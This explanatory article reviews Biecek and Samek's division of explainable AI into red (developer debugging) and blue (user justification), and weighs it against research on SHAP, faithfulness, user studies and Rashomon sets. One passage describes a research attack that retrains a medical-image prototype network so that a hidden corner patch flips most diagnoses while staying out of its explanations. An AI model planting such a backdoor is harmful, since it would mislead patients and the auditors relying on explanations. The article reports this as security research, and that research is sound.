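# Red and blue explainable AI: Biecek and Samek's case for explaining models in order to question them

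## The division of explainable AI into red and blue, and how others have used it

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that show why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. A customer denied a bank loan may want such an explanation to learn what counted against her, while an engineer at the bank may want one to check whether the model has learned something wrong. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) say the field has mixed these two kinds of work together. They separate them into "blue" XAI, which justifies a model's decisions to users and affected people, and "red" XAI, which helps experts find a model's flaws and learn from the model. They argue that researchers neglect red XAI and that safe AI depends on it.

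Przemysław Biecek works at the University of Warsaw and Warsaw University of Technology, and Wojciech Samek at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. They posted a preprint in February 2024 and revised it in June. The final version, *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, appeared that July in the proceedings of ICML, a major machine-learning conference. It is a position paper that argues for a view of the field and reports no new experiments. It first rejects five common assumptions about explainable AI, then divides the field into red and blue, and ends with a list of research tasks.

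### What an explanation of a model looks like

Many XAI methods are post hoc, meaning they explain a model after it has been trained. The best known are LIME and SHAP. Both are feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output.

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in their 2016 paper "Why Should I Trust You?" It explains a model's answers one at a time. For an image, LIME hides different patches, runs the model on each altered copy and records how the answer changes. It then fits a small linear model to those answers, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood πₓ of the input x, and Ω is a penalty that grows with the complexity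 of g. The coefficients of g are the explanation. A patch with a large positive coefficient pushed the model toward its answer.

The most famous picture in that paper shows a husky that an image classifier mistook for a wolf. LIME's explanation highlighted the snow in the background and little of the animal. The classifier had learned to associate wolves with snow, a pattern that held in its training photographs but isn't a reliable way to tell wolves from dogs. An explanation that highlighted the animal's muzzle would have looked more sensible to most people, but it would have misrepresented how the model made its prediction. XAI researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes.

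SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It scores each feature of an input by how much the model's output changes when that feature is revealed. The change depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. The resulting scores φ₁ to φₙ satisfy f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the model's average output, so they add up to the difference between this particular output and the average. Lundberg and Lee called this property local accuracy and required two more. A feature that is absent must score zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's score must not fall.

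### The two colours

Neither method settles who will read the scores, or why. That is the subject of the division, which Biecek and Samek set out in a table of four questions. In condensed form:

| | Red XAI | Blue XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Why make explanations? | To research data, explore models and debug them | For responsible models, legal issues, trust in predictions and ethics |
| When do people read them? | Mostly during training | Mostly when the model is in use |
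| Who reads them? | Model developers, AI researchers, other power users | Lay users, customers, patients |
| What makes them good? | Faithful to model and data; actionable | Simple and easy to understand |

RED stands for Research, Explore, Debug, and BLUE, a more strained acronym, stands for responsiBle, Legal, trUst, Ethics. The colours also come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find weaknesses that someone can then fix, and a blue team defends it. The comparison fits red XAI better than blue, since a security blue team consists of specialists working on the system, whereas blue XAI addresses people who may know nothing about how the system works.

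The idea of two camps also comes from the statistician Leo Breiman's essay "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). Biecek and Samek read Breiman as seeing a widening gap between statisticians who wanted to understand data and others who wanted algorithms that predict well, and as writing to draw his colleagues toward practical problems that the first group was overlooking. They want to do the same for red XAI, so they use their division to advocate as well as to describe.

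Biecek and Samek's table gives typical perspectives of the two cultures, and they grant that many applications contain something of both. Blue XAI can also do more than reassure people. When a citizen asks where a decision came from, Biecek and Samek expect an explanation to help that person accept the decision or challenge it. This fits poorly with the paper's title, which opposes questioning to justifying, because a citizen who challenges a decision is also questioning it.

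Biecek and Samek's worked example is a hypothetical model that estimates a person's risk of dying from COVID-19 and so helps decide who gets a vaccine first. Biecek had taught with a similar model in his workshop *Explanation is a process*, which uses mortality data from a collaboration with the Polish Institute of Hygiene.

A patient, or the patient's doctor, is on the blue side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's average predicted risk is 2 per cent and one patient's is 7 per cent. SHAP might divide the five-point difference into four points for age, two for diabetes and minus one for sex. The patient wants to know why she ranks where she does, whether the record behind her score is right and whether the ranking is fair to people like her. "Mainly your age, and also your diabetes" may be all the explanation she needs. It leaves out part of the calculation, which is acceptable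 by the blue standard of simplicity.

A developer can compute the same scores for every patient in the data and will ask different questions, such as whether predicted risk rises steadily with age or dips in an age group with few patients. Another is whether the model relies on a variable that is only a proxy for something else, such as which hospital admitted the patient. Biecek and Samek illustrate one check of this kind with curves from several models fitted to the same COVID-19 data, including a linear model, a decision tree and a random forest. Each curve shows how predicted mortality changes with age and with the presence of other illnesses. Where the curves differ, the models cannot all be right about the disease. Examining the models is also useful when a disease is new, because a model may have picked up a pattern that doctors do not yet know.

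### Whether researchers neglect red XAI

Biecek and Samek base their claim that red XAI is neglected on review articles. They searched Google Scholar for highly cited XAI reviews from the previous year, and they discuss eleven. Six concentrate on trustworthiness, lay audiences and related human concerns. Three deal with how to evaluate explanations, and one of these covers debugging as well as trust. Only two count as red, one on medical imaging and one on debugging models. Biecek and Samek describe no systematic search and no rule for assigning a colour, so a reader cannot tell whether another eleven reviews would have divided similarly. Reviews also show only how the field is presented, and they could emphasise trust even if most researchers were building tools for one another.

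Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, counted research papers instead. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes-or-no questions about the claims of 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time in a check of 25 answers. Several of the questions can serve as rough proxies for the division into red and blue, though none uses those terms.

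These proxies suggest that red XAI is not neglected. Some 56 per cent of the papers claim to test faithfulness, the first virtue on the red list. About 76 per cent claim to demonstrate a practical effect, and the examples given in the question were all red purposes: debugging, better performance and the discovery of spurious correlations. Only 11 per cent claim a study with human users, which one would expect in work for a lay audience. The count leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common, so blue XAI may be published there instead. But Biecek and Samek were addressing a machine-learning conference, where blue work seems to be scarcer than red.

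The evidence still supports a weaker version of their complaint, that red XAI has plenty of papers but few proven results. The count is based on what papers claim, and a paper can claim a practical effect without having changed anyone's practice. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls helping to organise a 2023 workshop on XAI in use and being surprised by how few papers on applications it received. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) observes that DARPA, the US defence research agency, meant XAI for end users, but that in practice it has mostly helped developers with debugging, and that the existing methods don't serve even developers well.

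The 2024 paper also largely omits mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal components and computations that produce a neural network's behaviour. Its subject and its readers, who are largely developers and researchers, make it red on every row of the table. Biecek and Samek cite a few examples, including work on editing the facts that a GPT model stores, but they do not weigh this literature when they judge red XAI to be under-explored. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, it is the main topic of 19 per cent of papers, and its share rose from 8 per cent at ICML 2023 to 30 per cent at ICLR 2025. The reason for the omission may be social, as Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* that the older XAI community and the mechanistic one work mostly in parallel. Samek has since connected the two fields in BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI*, an announcement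 from the Berlin AI institute of which he is a fellow, where he describes earlier XAI methods for studying single neurons as the foundation of mechanistic interpretability.

Biecek and Samek have one reply that counting publications cannot refute: companies may treat good debugging methods as a "secret sauce" and keep them from competitors, which would make red XAI look smaller than it is. The work would then be not so much neglected as unpublished. Srinivas and his co-authors suspected something similar about useful applications and surveyed 34 people with direct experience of XAI methods. Only six worked in industry, though, so their answers reveal little about what firms keep to themselves.

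### Whether the division holds

Researchers had listed the purposes behind the colours well before 2024. In 2017, Samek, Thomas Wiegand and Klaus-Robert Müller gave four reasons for explanation: to verify a system, to improve it, to learn from it and to comply with the law. In 2018, Amina Adadi and Mohammed Berrada also gave four: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) repeats Adadi and Berrada's four and adds a list much like Samek's, with users' acceptance of the technology as a fifth purpose. Most of the purposes on these lists are red. Biecek and Samek add the division into two groups and the claim about which group needs more work.

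Biecek and Samek leave open how many subgroups the field has. They speak of "at least two goals", trust in a model's operation and high accuracy that lasts after deployment, and say that every subgroup needs clear objectives, however many there are. In a discussion of points raised in review, they allow for two more colours. Purple XAI would cover methods that both developers and end users can use, such as SHAP. Yellow XAI would cover processes, frameworks and benchmarks for evaluating XAI methods, without a fixed audience.

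Both purple and yellow are problematic additions. The table assigns colours according to purpose and audience, but purple is assigned to a method. If SHAP is purple, then so is much of feature attribution, which 71 per cent of the practitioners surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used. SHAP also probably does not suit end users. Biecek and Samek warn that people without technical knowledge may find SHAP and LIME very hard to understand, and Dhar and colleagues match methods of this type to developers and auditors, not to the people a decision affects. Yellow overlaps with red, because the paper elsewhere lists benchmarks and standards among the tasks of red XAI.

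The papers meant to exemplify each colour also fit badly. The LIME paper stands for red because of its husky example, but its title is about trust, the U in BLUE, and its experiments tested how people, some of them without training in machine learning, judged a model after seeing explanations. According to *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), significantly fewer users trusted the husky classifier after an explanation revealed its bias. The same study describes an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a faulty model when it came with a misleading explanation. The blue example is Zachary Lipton's "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2018), but Lipton criticises loose talk about trust and fairness, and Biecek and Samek open their paper with a quotation in which he does so.

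Auditors are the hardest to classify. In the 2024 paper, Biecek and Samek include people who audit models in the red audience, but they list law, fairness and ethics among the blue purposes. Someone who checks a credit model for unlawful discrimination is therefore red by audience and blue by purpose. Dhar and colleagues avoid this conflict by using four groups: developers; operators, such as doctors and bankers, who use a model's outputs in their work; validators, such as auditors and compliance officers; and subjects, whose lives the decisions affect. They add that one person may hold several roles. The German white paper that BIFOLD announced in 2025, with Samek as first author, uses seven personas, from an AI specialist to a basic end user. The division into red and blue may be enough to argue that developers need their own research, but it is too coarse for working out what a particular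 reader needs.

### Who has taken up the terms

Bello and colleagues make the fullest use of the division. Their framework builds an explanation in three levels, which they illustrate with a loan application. The first level, which they assign to red XAI, uses the trained model and knowledge of the field to produce a technically faithful explanation. At the second level, experts such as doctors or bankers question and refine the explanation in dialogue with the system. At the third, a large language model helps put the result into plain language for the applicant and society at large. The second and third levels are both blue, and a diagram of audiences in the same paper uses two shades of blue for different degrees of expertise.

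This classifies the doctor better than the original table did, because it no longer groups her with the patient. It doesn't make the border between red and blue any clearer, because experts at the second level may also correct the system's behaviour, which comes close to debugging. The tools Bello and colleagues recommend for that level include explAIner, an interactive program for diagnosing and refining models. Biecek and Samek cite the same program in their agenda for red XAI. Bello and colleagues also repeat the claim that red XAI is relatively untapped, citing only the 2024 paper.

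Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, use the colours in a scheme for governing AI systems that nobody can fully explain. They define the terms much as Biecek and Samek do, with red for developers and auditors and blue for lay users and decision makers. They describe a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. After an audit, the agency adds specific grounds for each denial, references to the rules and a route of appeal, and Herrera and Calderón call these changes "RED XAI interventions". By the table they are blue, because the reader is a member of the public who has received a decision. The label may be a slip, but it is an easy one to make because the applicant wants to question the decision.

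Francisco Herrera, of the University of Granada, co-wrote both of these papers. He also co-wrote one of the eleven reviews that Biecek and Samek had classed as blue, so at least one researcher whose work they put in that category has adopted their terms. Biecek and Samek's paper has drawn little response outside his circle. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not cite it, although they argued about the same field's priorities at the same conference two years later, and critics seem not to have used the terms even to dispute them.

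## Five assumptions the authors reject, and the evidence on them

Before dividing explainable AI into red and blue, Biecek and Samek list five beliefs about the field that they call fallacies: that every model is either interpretable or a black box, that one best explanation method exists, that a prediction has a true explanation, that user studies are the ultimate test of a method, and that explanations exist to raise users' trust. They accept that some of these beliefs suit some situations, but they argue that applying them to the whole field holds back work meant for developers. They give each belief one paragraph and few examples, so most of the evidence for and against these beliefs comes from other researchers.

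### Interpretable models and black boxes

Researchers often call linear regressions and decision trees transparent, and reserve explanation methods for neural networks and other complex models. Biecek and Samek object that a linear model with hundreds of variables is also hard to follow, and that even ten parameters can be too many. They also think calling a model transparent is harmful because it suggests that the model is correct and unbiased. A linear model fitted to biased lending records will reproduce the bias, even if its coefficients are easy to read.

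Cynthia Rudin of Duke University is the best-known opponent of explaining black boxes, but she does not hold the view Biecek and Samek reject. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones, such as a model whose output can only rise as a certain variable rises. Her claim is about which models to use for decisions that deeply affect someone's life, as in bail or medicine. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey she co-wrote, restates her rule that nobody should use a black box for such a decision without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

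Rudin argues that complex models often predict no better than simple ones when data come as a table of meaningful features. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes are equally accurate.

She also argues that no explanation of a black box can be fully faithful. If it matched the model everywhere, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten. Even when it agrees, it may rely on different factors from the model. Age and criminal record correlate with race in rearrest data, so an explanation could reproduce a model's predictions by citing race even if the model never uses it.

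Biecek and Samek reply that this criticism applies only to blue XAI. They read Rudin as attacking "XAI-washing", their term for using explanations to cover up for models that may not work. Red XAI has the opposite aim, and they recommend it for any model, above all in high-stakes decisions.

The reply only partly works. Rudin names troubleshooting as one of the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model, and she warns that a developer with a black box and an imperfect explanation has two models to troubleshoot instead of one. That is an objection to red XAI. A better answer is that a developer can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it. If LIME highlights the snow behind a husky, the developer can change the background and see whether the prediction changes. A defendant whom a court program has rated dangerous can't run such experiments. Testing limits the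 damage from misleading explanations, but it doesn't help with flaws that no explanation points to, and it is no reason to keep a black box where three rules would work as well.

Rudin's approach is harder to apply to images, because nobody can write a short list of rules for recognising a bird. One alternative is a prototype network, such as ProtoPNet or ProtoViT, both introduced in papers she co-wrote. Such a network stores small patches of training images as "prototypes" and classifies a new image by how closely its parts resemble them. The explanation shows which parts of the new image matched which prototypes, for example a bird's wing matched to a similar wing from a training image.

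Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether those pairs mean what they seem to mean. They trained ProtoViT to identify bird species, then replaced each of its prototypes with the patch from a photograph of a car that the network represented most similarly. After some further training, the most accurate of three versions still identified 85.7 per cent of the birds, against 87.2 per cent with bird prototypes. The smallest version's accuracy fell further, from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent. In one explanation, the main evidence that a bird was a least auklet was the similarity of its eye to a car's headlight.

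The explanation is accurate in one sense, because the altered network does compute its answer from those car patches. But "similar" here refers to the network's internal numbers, and a person who sees two bird wings side by side will assume it has its ordinary meaning. The car prototypes reveal the difference between these two meanings, which may be just as large when the prototypes show birds.

In a second experiment, Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Net, a prototype network for medical images. They retrained it so that a small patch in the corner of an image would change the diagnosis without showing up in the explanation. In this disguised attack's best result on skin lesions, the patch changed 91 per cent of diagnoses, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by a tenth of a point.

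Both attacks require full access to the model and its data, and both target prototype networks. Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to do better, but they did not attack any. These models first predict features that people have named, such as wing colour, and then classify from those features alone. The results do not affect the three rules about rearrest, but they show that a deep network described as interpretable can still need the questioning that Biecek and Samek recommend for every model.

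### One best method

Biecek and Samek see the second belief in how researchers present new methods. A typical paper lists desirable properties and then introduces a method that has them, as Lundberg and Lee did with SHAP, and readers may conclude that the search is over. But methods can differ because they measure different things. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of SHAP that differ in this way, and the difference is easy to show with numbers.

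Suppose a bank's risk score is f(x) = x₁, where x₁ is an applicant's debt in standard deviations above the average. The bank also records the applicant's number of credit cards, x₂, on the same scale, but the model doesn't use it. The two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. One applicant has a value of 1 on both. Her score is 1 and the average score is 0, so her SHAP values must add up to 1.

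The "interventional" version ignores the link between the features, so revealing her number of cards changes nothing, and debt gets 1 and cards get 0. The "observational" version uses each revealed feature to estimate the hidden ones. If her number of cards is revealed first, it raises her expected debt, and so her expected score, from 0 to 0.8, and revealing the debt adds 0.2. If the debt is revealed first, it adds 1 and the cards add nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.6 for debt and 0.4 for cards.

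The first answer describes what the model uses, and the second describes which facts about the applicant help predict its output. Chen and colleagues found a use for each. With real loan data, they reset applicants' features to the average one at a time, and the predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the 40. *Null importance* (2026) shows that even the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on how the analyst sets up the calculation.

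This supports Biecek and Samek, but it also reveals a problem with their table. Checking what a model uses and learning about a disease from it are both red purposes, so knowing that a task is red is not enough to choose a method. In the table, they require red explanations to be faithful "to model and data", but in the bank example no single set of scores can be faithful to both.

Different methods can also give conflicting explanations, which 84 per cent of the data scientists interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reported meeting in their daily work. Biecek and Samek would call many such explanations complementary. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024), Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg are less hopeful, because it is often unclear which question a feature attribution method answers. Two explanations complement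 each other only if the reader knows what each one measures.

Having several explanation methods to choose from also helps anyone with something to hide. Ulrike von Luxburg made this point in a 2023 talk that Jessica Hullman described on a statistics blog. A company that must explain why it refused a loan has little reason to reveal how its model works, and it can pick an explanation that is faithful by some definition but leaves out what matters. Developers examining their own model have no such motive, so this risk mainly applies to blue XAI and to outside auditors who depend on the company for explanations.

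### A true explanation

In medical imaging, researchers often score an explanation against an expert's annotation. For example, a radiologist outlines the tumour on a scan, and researchers treat the outlined region, or mask, as the true explanation. If E is the set of pixels the explanation highlights and M is the mask, a common score is |E ∩ M| / |E ∪ M|, the area they share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

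Suppose a model detects cancer by reading a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, because that hospital treats more cancer patients. A faithful explanation highlights the label and scores 0, while an unfaithful one that highlights the tumour could score 1. Biecek and Samek warn that a mismatch may come from a fault in the model, which is what a developer hopes to find. They also note that some problems have no possible mask and that some decisions have several equally valid explanations. They accept this scoring only in highly controlled settings, such as a benchmark that Samek helped to build, and otherwise prefer to treat explaining as an interactive process.

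Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that the field pays too little attention to correctness. In one of their examples, a model predicts Y from two features: X₂, which is statistically unrelated to Y, and X₁, which equals Y − X₂. The best model adds the two features, which cancels X₂ and leaves exactly Y, so X₂ gets a weight of 1, the same as X₁. Statisticians call a feature like X₂ a suppressor. Age could be a suppressor in a model that predicts a disease from blood pressure. If the disease affects blood pressure but is unrelated to age, the model may still need age to account for what pressure is normal for the patient.

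SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods give importance to suppressors, so a doctor could wrongly conclude that the disease is linked to age. The usual test of faithfulness removes a feature and checks whether predictions get worse. It doesn't catch this problem, because predictions do get worse without X₂. The example also strengthens the case against calling simple models transparent, since a reader who doesn't know how the features are related will misread even this linear model with only two weights.

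Whether it is an error to call X₂ important depends on the question. A developer deciding which inputs to delete needs to know that the model relies on X₂, but the same information could mislead a scientist looking for signs of disease. Haufe and colleagues accept that different purposes need different notions of correctness. They want researchers to define each problem formally, design a method to solve it, and test the method on artificial data in which the right answer is known. Their proposal is compatible with rejecting a single true explanation, but it requires more than an interactive process, which provides no way to tell when an explanation is wrong. They also challenge red XAI in particular, because they argue that current attribution methods are unreliable for purposes including diagnosing models and making scientific discoveries.

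In a 2025 ICML paper, Bordt and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing explanations with ordinary statistics. An explanation reduces a model to a few numbers, usually for a particular input, much as a mean reduces a whole distribution to one number. Bordt and colleagues find the idea of a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median is the true summary of incomes absurd. Both are useful because people know what they measure and where they mislead, as when a few very high incomes pull up the mean. A counterfactual explanation has a similarly clear meaning, since it shows what would have to change to get a different prediction.

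The comparison supports Biecek and Samek's view that a model has no single true explanation, but it does not make every explanation acceptable. Once someone has asked for the median, only one number is right. In the bank example, the correct score for the credit cards is 0 or 0.4, depending on the question, and 0.2 is wrong for both questions.

### User studies as the final test

Biecek and Samek complain that reviewers often expect authors to test new XAI methods on a wide range of users, which makes it hard to publish techniques meant only for developers. End users never see the explanations that a developer consults while building a model. Studies can also recruit the wrong people, as when medical students stand in for expert radiologists. Biecek and Samek do not count how often reviewers make this demand. Samek co-wrote both papers they cite as examples of developer techniques, so the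 complaint may come from experience.

If reviewers do insist on user studies, few papers report them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested explanations on people. Many of the tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, and many research teams asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable.

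The true share is probably higher than 0.7 per cent, because the search missed any paper that mentions its user study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7 per cent, but they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure of 11 per cent falls between the two. None of these figures measures how many papers reviewers rejected, but they show that researchers can and usually do publish without a user study.

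Biecek and Samek are right that a tool for developers shouldn't be judged by how well it serves a lay audience. But developers are users too, and possibly the main ones. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey of organisations that often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting. Technical skill also doesn't guarantee understanding. Suh and colleagues point to evidence that experts can be vastly overconfident about XAI methods they helped to design.

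*Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (Davis, Glenski and colleagues, 2020) outlines a way to study developers. Researchers first collect a model's mistakes and agree on the cause of each, such as a hidden object or a lack of training examples. They then ask participants to find the causes, giving the explanations to a randomly chosen half. If that half does no better, the explanations have not helped. This experiment would apply Biecek and Samek's own standard, that a good method measurably benefits its intended reader. It also avoids asking people whether they like an explanation. Haufe and colleagues distrust such judgments because an expert may reject a correct explanation when the model has learned a pattern that people don't yet know.

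Some papers still need no participants. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, separate the question of what counts as an explanation, which calls for conceptual and mathematical work, from the question of which explanation serves a particular person, which calls for an experiment. A researcher who uses a model to estimate a quantity can check the estimate's accuracy without participants, but one who claims that a method helps developers find bugs needs to test it with developers.

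### Explanation as a way to win trust

The last assumption is that explanations should make users trust a model more. Biecek and Samek answer that many users have no wish or ability to study explanations, and that developers have other reasons for wanting them. Davis and colleagues trace the assumption to the makers of early recommendation systems, who understood their own programs and used explanations to persuade a sceptical public. The makers of deep neural networks no longer understood their systems, but the habit of measuring trust continued.

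Many researchers have since changed the goal to "appropriate trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is. DARPA's XAI programme, announced in 2016, popularised the phrase. By this standard an explanation succeeds when it lowers trust in a bad model, so Biecek and Samek are partly attacking a position that others had already abandoned. Appropriate trust is a more modest goal, but it is still hard to reach. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants expected a system to be right in 67.3 per cent of cases when it was right in only 42.9 per cent. They recommend measuring whether an explanation helps with a task and letting trust develop through experience. Bordt and colleagues doubt that any single statistic could measure something as broad as trust.

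Freiesleben and König published a list of eight misconceptions a year before Biecek and Samek's paper. They too reject the ideas that there is a single best method, that every paper needs human studies, and that explanations should be designed to win trust. But they set stricter standards for what should replace these ideas, and advise researchers to discard a method if they cannot name a situation in which it would help someone. They also warn that benchmarks with no agreed right answer turn into advertising, because researchers judge rival methods by criteria they chose for their own methods.

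Freiesleben and König differ most from Biecek and Samek over justification. For them, a justification gives good reasons for a decision, while an explanation gives the actual reasons. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant a loan because of her postcode, and the bank tells her that her credit history is short. That may be a good reason to refuse her, but she could spend a year improving her credit history and be refused again. In their table, Biecek and Samek require faithfulness only for red XAI and simplicity for blue, but an applicant who wants to challenge the decision needs an explanation that is both faithful and simple.

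## The research agenda and its growth into "Model Science"

Biecek and Samek end their 2024 paper with five tasks for red XAI: combining complementary explanations, building benchmarks and shared tools, looking for unexpected flaws, comparing models that perform equally well, and using explanations to make scientific discoveries. They have since made this agenda part of a larger proposal for a discipline that studies trained models. Biecek and Samek (2025) introduced the proposal in *Model Science*, and Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) revised it in *The Case for Model Science*.

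### Several explanations at once

Since different methods answer different questions, Biecek and Samek want tools that show several explanations of one model side by side or in sequence. Such a tool would take a model, some data and a user's question, and return a set of linked answers. For the COVID-19 model, it might start with one patient's SHAP scores, then show how her predicted risk would change with age, and then the same curve for all patients. A developer could then investigate any difference between her curve and the general one.

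A 2025 study that Samek co-wrote combines two kinds of explanation for CLIP, a model that links images with text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's internal activity into many features, to find out what CLIP represents. They then estimated how much each feature contributed to an output. According to *Model Science*, this exposed hidden biases, including that stray text in images strongly influences CLIP. Both steps were needed because a model can represent text without using it, and researchers can learn little from a feature's high score unless they know what the feature represents.

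### Flaws that nobody expects

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test for it. Biecek and Samek also want to find "unknown unknowns", flaws that nobody has thought to look for, and they propose automating part of the search. Software would explain each prediction in a large set from one model and group similar explanations. A person could then inspect a few cases from each group, and would probably notice a group in which the model relied only on the corner of the image. Biecek and Samek still expect this work to require imagination, and they want machine-learning courses to teach it.

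Later work shows what such a search can find. Kauffmann, Samek and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained without labelled examples can also rely on irrelevant cues, such as logos or fine-grained noise in images. Sobieski and Biecek developed "global counterfactual directions", which are changes to a model's internal representation of an image that flip a classifier's answer for many images. If one of these changes added a hospital's label to a scan, the developer would discover a flaw they had not suspected.

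Neither method shows how many flaws it has missed. Researchers could estimate this number by planting known flaws in a model and counting how many a method finds, which would require a benchmark.

### Benchmarks and tools

Biecek and Samek think debugging is well suited to benchmarks, and they point to long-running contests in other fields, such as CASP, in which researchers predict protein structures. They want benchmarks to show where the field needs new methods, not to pick a single best one. They also want standard software for exploring models, perhaps based on existing libraries such as Biecek's DALEX.

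*Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* (2026) compares three models that predict whether a molecule acts against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Each model represents molecules differently and has its own explanation method, so the study converts all the explanations into scores for fragments of a molecule. It then checks whether the explanations pick out the known core structures of drugs, handle "activity cliffs" (pairs of very similar molecules with very different activity), agree with the predictions, and stay stable when training conditions change. All three models predicted well and identified important drug structures.

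Checking explanations against known structures has the same weakness as scoring them against a radiologist's outline of a tumour. If a model identified a new kind of antibiotic, faithful explanations of its predictions would score badly. Activity cliffs provide a fairer test. If a model gives different predictions for two molecules that differ in only one part, that part must be responsible for the difference, whatever chemists believe.

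By 2026 Biecek and his co-authors had become warier of benchmarks. *The Case for Model Science* describes a "benchmark treadmill", in which researchers optimise models for a test until the models pass it without gaining the ability it was meant to measure, then replace the test with a new one. The paper criticises only benchmarks for models, but benchmarks for explanation methods could fail in the same way. The paper also reports that existing measures of explanation quality often contradict one another.

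### Models that perform equally well

Breiman, whose essay inspired the red and blue division, observed that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same crime differently. *Can we Agree?* (2023) gives a formal definition of the resulting set of models:

R(F, f\*, ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε }

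Here F is the class of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss, or error, of a model f, and f\* is the best model in the class. The Rashomon set R contains every model whose loss is within a margin ε of the best.

In *Performance is not enough*, Biecek, Baniecki and colleagues (2023) generated artificial data with three input variables, each pair correlated at 0.9. The outcome was y = sin((3x₁ + x₂)/5) plus random noise, so x₃ had no effect on it. They fitted four kinds of model to the data and tested them on separate data from the same source. All four explained 72.9 per cent of the variation in y and had a root mean squared error of 0.354.

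Suppose the loss is the mean squared error, and F contains these four models and the true formula. The noise has a standard deviation of one third, so even the true formula has a loss of about 0.111. The four models each have a loss of about 0.125. A margin of 0.015 therefore puts all four in the Rashomon set, while a margin of 0.01 leaves all four out. Their losses differ from one another by less than 0.0002, but they use the variables very differently:

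| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | Main influence, along a curve | One third of the weight of x₁ | No influence |
| Linear model | Main influence, along a straight line | Less than one third of the weight of x₁ | Small negative weight |
| Decision tree | Only variable used | Ignored | Ignored |
| Random forest | Twice as important as x₂ or x₃ | Positive influence | Positive influence |
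| Neural network | As important as x₂ | As important as x₁ | Influence changes direction |

The differences come from how each model learns. A decision tree splits the data on one variable at a time, and once it has used x₁, the closely correlated x₂ and x₃ add little. A random forest averages many trees, each built using random selection of variables, so x₃ often takes the place of x₁. A scientist who fitted only the forest would wrongly conclude that x₃ affects y, and the forest's accuracy would give them no reason to doubt that conclusion.

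Biecek and colleagues engineered this result by trying a few dozen settings of the formula and then about a thousand random versions of the training data until the scores matched. The quartet therefore shows that equal accuracy can hide different relationships, but not how often this happens. The comparison also relies on partial dependence curves, which show a model's average prediction as one variable changes and the others keep their usual spread. Because the variables are so strongly correlated, the curves include combinations of values that hardly ever occur, and the researchers recommend using other kinds of curve.

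A method for studying a Rashomon set takes data, a class of models and a margin, and finds what the good models have in common. Model class reliance, which Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici introduced in 2019, gives the lowest and highest importance of a variable across the set. In the quartet, the range for x₃ would start at zero because the tree does not use it, which would show that good predictions do not require x₃. A developer can also search the set for a model that is simpler or less discriminatory than the current one and almost as accurate. Rudin's work on these methods gives her common ground with researchers who explain black boxes. For most complex models, though, nobody yet knows how to describe the whole set.

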